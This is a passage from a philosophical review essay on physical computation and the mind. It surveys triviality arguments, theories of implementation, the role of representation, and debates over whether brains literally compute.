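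Chalmers showed that the mapping can also cover what would have happened had the system started differently, if the system has a clock and a dial. The clock goes through its states in a fixed order whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose an automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. With the dial at 1, label successive ticks of the clock A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, label them C, D, C, D. Even if the dial stays at 1 throughout, the system would have gone from C to D, as the rules require, had the dial been at 2. Nearly every object already contains something that can serve as a clock and a dial, and if the clock is missing, adding a wristwatch would supply one.

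This is the strongest of the four, because it defeats both the simple mapping account and an improved version of it. Chalmers, though, takes it mainly as a reason to stop using automata without inputs in theories of the mind. Such an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

According to Sprevak's abstract, the arguments vary in strength, scope and plausibility, but they rule out the classical mapping theory, on which a system implements a computation if it has the same structure. More sophisticated theories can defeat the arguments, but doing so has drawbacks. To limit these, he tentatively proposes pluralism about implementation, the view that different theories are right in different contexts. Downey writes more loosely in his review that the arguments "ultimately succeed".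 They succeed only against the classical mapping theory, and someone who rejects that theory can still deny that walls run word processors.

### Causal structure

Chalmers keeps the idea of a mapping but adds a causal requirement. On his theory, a system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. One state must reliably cause the next, including in situations that could arise but never do.

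He also considers inputs and outputs, which help less than one might expect. One machine might output 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers proves that the first machine also implements the second if it is given a dial and a memory that records every input. This is awkward for cognitive scientists, who often agree about how people respond to a stimulus but disagree about the processes in between.

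Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have parts. Each part corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must be able to vary independently. A computation with three cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has eight possible overall states, and the system must be arranged so that each of the eight would cause the correct next state. With twenty cells, there are more than a million possible states. Chalmers concludes that very few physical systems have the right structure for any given complex computation.

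A drawback of the theory is that it implies everything computes something, since everything has some causal structure. Chalmers accepts this. Computation does not become trivial in the way Putnam described, because a rock and a laptop still perform very different computations. But we learn little from the bare statement that the mind computes, and only statements about which computations it performs can be explanatory.

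Sprevak objected in 2012 that Chalmers's theory does not fit every kind of computer. A Turing machine, for instance, keeps the symbols on its tape separate from the control states that determine what happens to them. Chalmers would redescribe both as entries in one long list, which loses the distinction, so a system that meets his conditions may be a different machine with the same outputs. Sprevak also argued that the theory fails to block the triviality arguments.

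Another difficulty, which Shagrir raises in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, is that one system may implement several complex automata at the same time. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, as Chalmers believes, a single system could have several minds. Chalmers could avoid this problem by giving up that belief, but he developed his theory of implementation partly to defend it.

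### Functions and representations

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account is stricter about what computes. It defines a computing system as a mechanism that has organized parts and the function of processing something by rules that depend only on differences within that thing, not on its material. This property is called medium independence. Addition is medium-independent because brass wheels or transistors can do it equally well. A stomach also has a function, but it doesn't compute, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food and acid. A rock doesn't compute either, because its parts are not organized to do anything.

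Piccinini's account also allows for mistakes. If a faulty calculator shows 84 for 47 + 38, he can say that it has miscalculated, whereas a purely causal theory implies that it has correctly computed some other function. To say this, Piccinini needs facts about what a mechanism is for. If those facts depended on how an observer chose to regard the object, the triviality problem would return.

In the handbook's chapter on implementation, Ritchie and Piccinini argue that any theory able to avoid the most damaging result, that everything computes everything, sharply limits how far psychologists can work independently of neuroscientists. Their argument supports Colombo's view that hypotheses about computations and about neurons constrain each other. The limit will disappoint anyone who hoped to study the mind's software and leave its hardware to others, but it seems acceptable, since a psychologist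 who proposes a computation that no brain could perform is wrong about what the mind computes.

Semantic theorists instead hold that only systems with representations compute. Shagrir defends such a view in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. It counts minds and laptops as computers and excludes most other things, which is roughly what people expect. But mathematicians and computer scientists do not seem to need representation to define computation. Semantic theorists must also explain what makes a state a representation, because if anyone can interpret any state as standing for anything, every object will again compute whatever anyone likes.

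Williams thinks that semantic and non-semantic theorists are often answering different questions. One is what a physical system must be like to have a given computational structure. The other is which process the system is performing, such as adding or multiplying. On her view, a mapping theory can answer the first and a semantic theory the second. This removes some of the apparent conflict, but each side still has to solve its own triviality problem.

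### Accepting the mappings

Two later replies do not try to rule out the unwanted mappings. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, keeps the simple mapping account and grants that a bucket of water implements whatever program the brain does. To conclude that the bucket has a mind, one must also assume that implementing the right program is sufficient for having one, and he rejects that assumption. Cognitive scientists start from things that people do, such as learning a language or planning a journey, and look for computations that help to explain them. A bucket does none of these things, so a computational psychologist has nothing to explain about it.

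Schweizer's reply deals well with the absurd conclusion that buckets think. It helps less with the slow laptop, because on his view the laptop still implements both sorting methods. Implementation therefore can't single out the method that explains the laptop's speed, and Schweizer says that considerations from the particular explanatory project must do this.

Curtis-Trudel proposes an answer to that remaining problem by comparing computing to counting, using an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. The same pile on a table is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because a question about number is always about some kind of thing. Likewise, he argues, a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, a way of grouping its physical states and assigning values to the groups. The rock runs A, B, A, B under one scheme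 and A, B, C, A under another. Once somebody has fixed the scheme, we have to investigate whether a system implements a given computation, and it may well not.

This works best for things that people build, because the engineer's purposes determine the scheme. For brains, Curtis-Trudel says that the right scheme is an open empirical question. Evidence about behaviour and brain structure will exclude many candidates, but researchers may choose among the rest for convenience or familiarity. There may therefore be no single, fully objective answer to what a brain computes, though the same could be said about many models in other sciences.

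### Stricter conditions on mappings

Neal Anderson and Piccinini took the opposite course in 2024 with their robust mapping account. Besides requiring the states and transitions to match, they require each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to. The rock fails this test because its temperature carries too much information. Someone who knows only that the automaton is in state A cannot tell whether this is the first A or the second, but someone who knows that the rock is at 10 degrees can. The clock and dial seem to fail for the same reason, since a reading of the clock also shows how far the sequence has gone.

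The condition is attractive because it explains what was wrong with counting the rock as a computer without appealing to purposes or meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as covering several earlier objections, including the complaint that Putnam groups physically dissimilar states. Piccinini co-wrote the encyclopedia's article, so its favourable account of his theory is not independent.

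Jack Copeland had made a simpler objection in 1996. In genuine computation, people fix the mapping first and then use the computation to learn something about the system. Putnam chose the computation first and then divided the rock's history to fit it, so whoever made the mapping had already done all the computing. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar reply. It proposes a measure that counts only independent outputs. Relabelling a wall's states afterwards produces none, so the wall scores about zero. This requirement keeps the measure from being trivial, but it doesn't help the simple mapping account, which has no such requirement.

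Causal requirements may also be insufficient to avoid triviality, though many philosophers have assumed they are enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers theories on which a computational model must correctly predict the effects of interventions on the system. The paper discusses newer triviality results that arise even under this requirement, and observes that these results place no restriction on the mapping between the model and the system. This suggests that a theory needs limits on the mapping as well as a causal requirement.

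The older argument from interpretation also has defenders. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that a logic gate can perform different logical functions under different readings of its voltages, and infers that what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping. But the gate has only a few possible readings, which is much less damaging than if it could be read as performing any function. For example, no relabelling of high and low voltages will turn an AND gate into one that detects whether its two inputs differ.

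### Pluralism and scepticism

Each of these theories lacks something that somebody wanted. Sprevak's pluralism about implementation is meant to address this by allowing different theories for different purposes. An engineer might need a theory that distinguishes a working calculator from a faulty one, while a physicist might be content with one based only on causal structure. One could accept this pluralism without accepting the editors' pluralism about models, or the reverse.

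If pluralism is right, "the brain computes" could be true on one theory of implementation and false on another, so people who disagree about it would first have to settle which theory applies. If the interests of scientists decide that, then implementation depends partly on minds and may lose the objectivity that made the simple mapping account attractive. A pluralist could reply that the context only determines which relation people mean, and that whether the brain stands in that relation to a computation is still a matter of fact.

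Sprevak thinks philosophers should welcome triviality arguments because they show what a good theory of implementation has to do. In the handbook's chapter on consciousness, Colin Klein likewise treats sceptical arguments as a reason to develop better theories. Tim Maudlin's 1989 argument is a good candidate for this treatment. As Chalmers describes it, Maudlin asked what would happen if someone blocked a connection in a part of the system that was idle at the time. The system would go through exactly the same states, but some facts about what it would have done in other circumstances would change. If those facts help determine what it computes, and computation determines consciousness, then blocking an idle connection could alter or end an experience, which Maudlin found implausible. Klein had proposed in 2008 that implementation depends on the dispositions a system manifests as it moves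 from one state to the next. A computationalist who accepts a theory of this kind can try to explain why idle parts make no difference while still denying that the rock computes, since the rock has no disposition to go from 10 degrees to 11.

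## Whether brains literally compute, and whether computing needs representation

Even if a theory of implementation implies that rocks and walls don't compute, it may not settle which computation a real computer performs. *The Cognitive Basis of Computation* (chapter 20), by Hutto, Myin and colleagues, gives an example that Sprevak used in 2010. A circuit has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts, and it outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. It is an AND gate if 5 volts means "true" and an OR gate if 5 volts means "false".

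| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | 5 volts means "true" (AND) | 5 volts means "false" (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The voltages are the same on both readings, so no test of the circuit by itself can show which gate it is. Chalmers's causal requirement doesn't distinguish the gates either, because the circuit reliably produces the right output on both readings. Sprevak concluded in 2010 that the two gates differ in what their voltages represent. If this is true of computers in general, Fodor was right that nothing computes without representing something.

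Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, supports this conclusion by imagining the same gate in two robot arms. If we use the circuit above as the gate, one arm has two pressure sensors that each send 5 volts when touched, and the arm moves when the gate outputs 5 volts. It moves only when both sensors are touched, which we would explain by saying that the gate computes AND. In the other arm, a touched sensor sends 0 volts, and the arm moves when the gate outputs 0 volts. Touching either sensor is now enough to move the arm, so we would say that the gate computes OR. Since the gate is physically the same in both arms, something outside it must determine which explanation applies. Shagrir thinks the explanation depends on what the voltages represent.

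Some theorists reply that the circuit performs only one computation, turning certain pairs of voltages into a certain voltage, and that we add the labels "AND" and "OR". Others think the circuit's connections determine which computation it performs. Frances Egan, who wrote the handbook's chapter on representational content, takes a view of this kind in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. The two arms behave differently because of the voltages that reach the gate and their effects, which are facts about causes, not about meaning. An engineer with a wiring diagram could predict every movement of both arms without asking what any voltage represents.

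Egan's reply shows that we can explain the movements without representation. It is less clear that we can say which logical function the gate computes, since "true" and "false" don't appear in a wiring diagram. Shagrir adds that the same ambiguity can arise for a whole system, including its wiring. Even if computing doesn't require representation, most of the brain's computations could still involve it.

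### Egan, Ramsey and Cao on representation

If what a system computes depends on what its states represent, something has to determine what they represent. Egan, in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, reviews attempts to explain this naturalistically, that is, without presupposing meaning. On one theory, a brain state means "cat" because cats cause it. But cat-like patterns on the retina also cause it, so the theory has to explain why the state doesn't mean those patterns instead. On another theory, a state means whatever it has the biological function of indicating. The state that makes a frog's tongue snap at a passing insect might then mean "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing", and supporters of the theory have proposed all three.

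Egan's own solution distinguishes two kinds of content, which she illustrates with Marr's theory of how people see edges. In that theory, the visual system computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which blurs the image slightly to remove noise and then measures how abruptly the light changes from place to place. A simplified version skips the blurring and works on one row of light intensities, such as 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20. For each point except the two at the ends, it adds the neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 10, −10 and 0, and the switch from positive to negative marks the boundary between dark and light.

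Egan holds that the inputs and outputs of this process represent numbers. She calls this mathematical content and regards it as essential, because a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different mechanism. She calls "edge" cognitive content, which is part of a "gloss" that theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. If sharp changes in light didn't usually coincide with the boundaries of objects, the same mechanism would do the same mathematics without helping anyone to see, and theorists might not describe it as representing edges.

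The gloss lets theorists say that the mechanism has misrepresented a shadow when, in dim light, it responds to the shadow as it normally responds to an edge. The gloss also removes the puzzle about the frog, because the question of what the frog represents need not have a single correct answer. A biologist explaining the frog's place in its environment may prefer "fly", while one studying how its eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing".

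Egan therefore doesn't need a naturalistic theory of what makes a state mean "edge" or "fly". She still relies on mathematical content, which she admits she hasn't reduced to anything else. The gates make this a problem, because AND and OR are mathematical functions. Shagrir argues that if a computational theory doesn't distinguish between them, mathematical content is only a gloss too. If it does, Egan has to say what makes 5 volts "true" in one arm and "false" in the other. Her appeal to causes explains why the arms behave differently, but input-output behaviour alone doesn't settle whether "true" and "false" belong in the theory.

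Other critics think that Egan gives cognitive content too small a role. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that neuroscientists find the relevant signals by looking for activity that accompanies some stimulus or behaviour, which they take to be the signal's content. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to look for something of this kind. This does little to weaken her position, because content can serve as a label that helps researchers find a signal without explaining what the signal does. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* challenges her more directly by arguing that content helps explain the results of some studies.

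William Ramsey (2018) is more optimistic about representation in *Maps, Models and Computational Simulations in the Brain*, which discusses the idea that the brain uses internal maps and models much as people use external ones. A traveller can plan a route on a street map because its layout matches the town's. Cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, are a natural candidate for an internal map, since neuroscientists often describe them as representing places. But Egan points out that structural resemblances are easy to find, and any set of brain states will match many different things. The same problem defeated the simple mapping account, and the remedy is again to add a condition, such as how the brain uses the map.

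According to Downey's summary, Rosa Cao argues that neuroscientific practice doesn't justify a representational understanding of the computational theory. Neuroscientists constantly speak of cells as representing things, but if Cao is right, that can't settle the dispute over the gates. Downey also reports that Nico Orlandi, in the chapter on perception, argues that the computational theory can accommodate ecological accounts if computing doesn't require representation. These accounts explain perception largely by the information available in an animal's surroundings, and many ecological theorists reject inner representations.

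### The sceptical argument of chapter 20

According to Downey, chapter 20 is the only one that is outright sceptical about the computational theory. In it, Hutto and colleagues challenge the idea that computation is the basis of cognition, so that nothing could perceive or reason without computing. They examine three theories of computation that might support this idea and find all three inadequate.

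Hutto and colleagues begin with theories on which computing requires representation. If thinking also requires computing, representations must have existed before social practices, because people had to think before they could have such practices. Social convention may explain why the word "cat" means cat, but it couldn't explain the content of the earliest representations. They hold that no causal or biological theory has explained it either. Egan's survey supports their view that no such theory has succeeded so far, though she thinks it would be premature to dismiss these theories.

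Chalmers's theory doesn't require representation, but it implies that anything with a causal structure computes something. Hutto and colleagues take an example from a 2011 paper by B. N. Towl. We can describe the balls on a pool table as adding vectors, or quantities that have a direction, but this doesn't help anyone understand the game. It would be different if someone used the balls to do sums. Hutto and colleagues conclude that, on Chalmers's theory, the claim that the brain computes is trivially true and explains nothing about cognition.

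This is a fair criticism of the bare claim that the brain computes, as Chalmers accepts, but particular computations can still explain things, as the slow laptop's sorting method does. Hutto and colleagues answer that we would still need an account of how the brain's computations make a difference to cognition. They are right, but cognitive scientists try to provide such accounts when they build and test their models.

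Chalmers also believes that most mental processes would survive any change of material that preserved the pattern of causes and effects. Hutto and colleagues doubt this, because an eye has to contain something sensitive to light and because neuroscientists keep discovering that details such as the location of particular neurotransmitters matter. The eye example is weak, since a camera could replace the light-sensitive part and leave the later processing as it was. The neurotransmitter findings are better evidence, though Hutto and colleagues regard the question as open.

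Piccinini's theory excludes pool tables, but it requires a computing system's "vehicles", the states or signals it operates on, to be medium-independent. Hutto and colleagues object that neural processes respond to concrete things such as voltages and chemicals. They cannot see how a concrete process could manipulate something defined by its abstract properties. In their view, medium independence is a feature of descriptions that fit several different processes, not of any single process.

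Kuokkanen and Rusanen (2018), in *Making too many enemies*, reply that this objection confuses an abstract description with an abstract thing. Someone explaining how the aeroplane *Spirit of St. Louis* flew can ignore its colour, but the aeroplane is still concrete. Similarly, Piccinini's vehicles are ordinary physical states, and theorists describe them without the properties that don't matter to the computation. In Morse code, for example, an operator can send a message with a lamp or a buzzer. Every flash or buzz is a physical event, but the receiver only has to tell long signals from short ones.

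The reply deals with the puzzle about manipulating abstractions, but it doesn't show that the brain's signals resemble Morse code. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar found in 2013 that typical neural signals are neither continuous, like those in an analog computer, nor strings of digits. They concluded that the brain computes in a way of its own. Hutto and colleagues think the same evidence makes it equally reasonable to conclude that the brain doesn't compute. Kuokkanen and Rusanen disagree, because Piccinini and Bahar also argued that the function of neural signals depends on the rate and timing of the impulses, which a silicon circuit could reproduce.

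Whether only rate and timing matter is partly an empirical question. If some of what the brain does also depends on chemistry that no other material could supply, that part fails Piccinini's condition. Philosophers also disagree about how strict the condition is and which properties meet it, as Coelho Mollo acknowledges in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*. He defends a theory like Piccinini's and describes the relevant properties as the ways a component can vary, whatever it is made of.

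Hutto and colleagues reject these theories and propose instead that computation depends on cognition. The first "computers" were people who calculated on paper, and what they were calculating depended on their social practices. A child who adds 47 and 38 and writes 82 has made a mistake in base ten, but 82 would be correct in base thirteen. The child is working in base ten because of the practice she has learned. Calculators compute because people build and use them to calculate. On this view, brains respond to regularities in the world through coordinated cascades of activity, but they don't compute, even when someone does a sum in her head.

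This is a good account of numerals, whose meanings are conventional, but it may not cover all computing. People built pumps before anyone knew that the heart was one, but the heart's pumping doesn't depend on human practices. People may likewise have first recognized computation in their own activities and later found it elsewhere.

The failure of three theories wouldn't show that brains don't compute. Hutto and colleagues say they have no room for a full survey, and they discuss Chalmers and Piccinini as representatives of a larger group. A better theory might avoid their objections. People can also know that something happens without having a good theory of what it is, as they could tell living things from dead ones long before there was a science of biology. In the chapter's abstract, Hutto and colleagues say only that there is no compelling evidence or argument that brains compute. Even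 if they are right, that is a reason to suspend judgement about whether brains compute, not to deny that they do.

To go further, they would need to show that their alternative explains perception and action at least as well as computational models do, but the chapter only sketches that alternative. Kuokkanen and Rusanen point out that some of the most elegant theories of skilled movement are purely computational. This is awkward for Hutto and Myin, who treat skilled activity as a basic form of cognition that needs no representation. Kuokkanen and Rusanen claim only that these arguments don't refute the idea that the mind computes.

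### Literal truth or analogy

In her chapter in Part 4, Mazviita Chirimuuta asks whether vision is literally or only metaphorically computational. According to Downey, she concludes that the computational approach is one of many fruitful stances that researchers can take towards vision. In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, she has since proposed a third possibility, that computational models of the brain are analogies. Scientists compare the brain with a machine they understand better, concentrate on the similarities, and leave out most of the biology. They can do this without a theory of implementation, which is an advantage given how much trouble those theories have caused.

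Chirimuuta defends this view in her 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted* and summarizes it in a blog post, *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*. Marr held that cells in the retina themselves compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Chirimuuta calls this the literal interpretation and recommends more caution. For example, the nervous system lacks a computer's clear division between inputs, outputs and the computation in between.

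In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, a reply posted on the same blog on 14 May 2024, Sprevak agrees that computational models simplify the brain, but denies that this makes them mere analogies. He points out that a pocket calculator is clearly a computer, and we say that it computes addition. This description is idealized, since addition applies to all numbers and a calculator can handle only those that fit on its display, but the calculator still literally computes.

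His other example is the optimizing compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular machine. To make the program run faster, the compiler may reorder the steps, replace calculations with tables of stored answers, or add operations that might turn out to be useful. The result can be incomprehensible to anyone who doesn't know what the programmer intended. We still say that the machine runs the original program, and at the right level of detail we mean this literally.

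Chirimuuta accepted that idealization doesn't by itself count against literal computation. But she pointed out that people design computers so that their causal structure matches the formal description closely enough to be useful. Nobody designed the brain, and she questioned the assumption that evolution works like a computer engineer.

In answer, Sprevak suggested that the need to survive and reproduce presents organisms with fairly well-defined computational problems. Evolution could therefore have tuned brains to solve these problems, much as engineers tune machines. Mohan Matthen, another philosopher, added that there can be a correct way to interpret the brain's states as computational even without a designer.

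The evolutionary reply shows that a computer doesn't need a designer, but it doesn't show that the brain is a computer. A sunflower seedling that follows the sun solves a problem we could describe mathematically, but it may do so simply because one side of its stem grows faster than the other. To show that an organism solves a problem by computing, we need to know how it solves the problem, and we need a theory of implementation to decide which methods count as computing.

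Chirimuuta replied that her argument concerns digital computers in particular. Engineers design these so that people can treat software separately from hardware. Evolution has no such aim, and in living things function and material usually depend closely on each other. She compared brain models with weather simulations, which predict a storm without reproducing one. She said that on the literal interpretation the brain would be unlike any other natural object, because a model of a few functional relationships could reproduce what it does. She found this implausible, but allowed that the brain may be much more like an analog computer, in which function and material are more closely connected.

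The comparison with the weather assumes that thinking is like a storm, which makes nothing wet when simulated, and not like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. Chirimuuta and Sprevak disagree about which of the two thinking is more like. Sprevak's compiler example also suggests that the separation doesn't have to be complete, since compiled programs exploit peculiarities of the hardware. But a programmer can compile the same program for a different machine, and nobody has yet moved a person's thinking to a different material. Chirimuuta's point about biology therefore gives some reason to be cautious about the literal interpretation but doesn't refute it.

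Egan has since had a similar argument with Michael Kirchhoff, whose book *The Idealized Mind* appeared in 2025. In his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff notes that the Laplacian of a Gaussian requires noise-free input and infinite precision, which neurons cannot have. Physicists treat molecules in an ideal gas as exerting no forces on one another, but don't believe this of real gases. He argues that neuroscientists should be equally careful about what they attribute to the brain. Egan had objected, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, that by this standard laptops don't compute either, because every physical system is noisy. She thinks it more plausible that such models are approximately true.

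In the discussion that followed, Egan asked what computing a function could be, beyond having a causal organization that we can interpret as computing it. Kirchhoff answered that the system must also actually compute it. Egan is right that noise and limited precision can't distinguish brains from laptops. But unless something limits which interpretations count, the view her question suggests faces the old triviality worry that almost any system computes almost any function.

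Some positions fall between literal computation and mere analogy. Haueis (2026), in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, reports Danielle Williams's proposal that part of cognition is computation even if the brain doesn't literally implement the descriptions in scientists' models. A computationalist who took this view could accept much of what Chirimuuta says about simplification.

Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, argues that computational explanations can succeed whether or not the brain is a computer. Researchers use the equations of fluid dynamics to study traffic jams without supposing that traffic is a fluid. Similarly, he says, neuroscientists can use the language and concepts of computer science to describe the brain's causal structure and ask questions about it. If he is right, they can go on explaining vision even if philosophers don't agree on what computing is. But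 someone who wants to know whether a machine could have a mind by running the same computations as a brain still needs to know what computing is and whether brains do it, because a useful analogy between brains and computers wouldn't show that a machine could have a mind.
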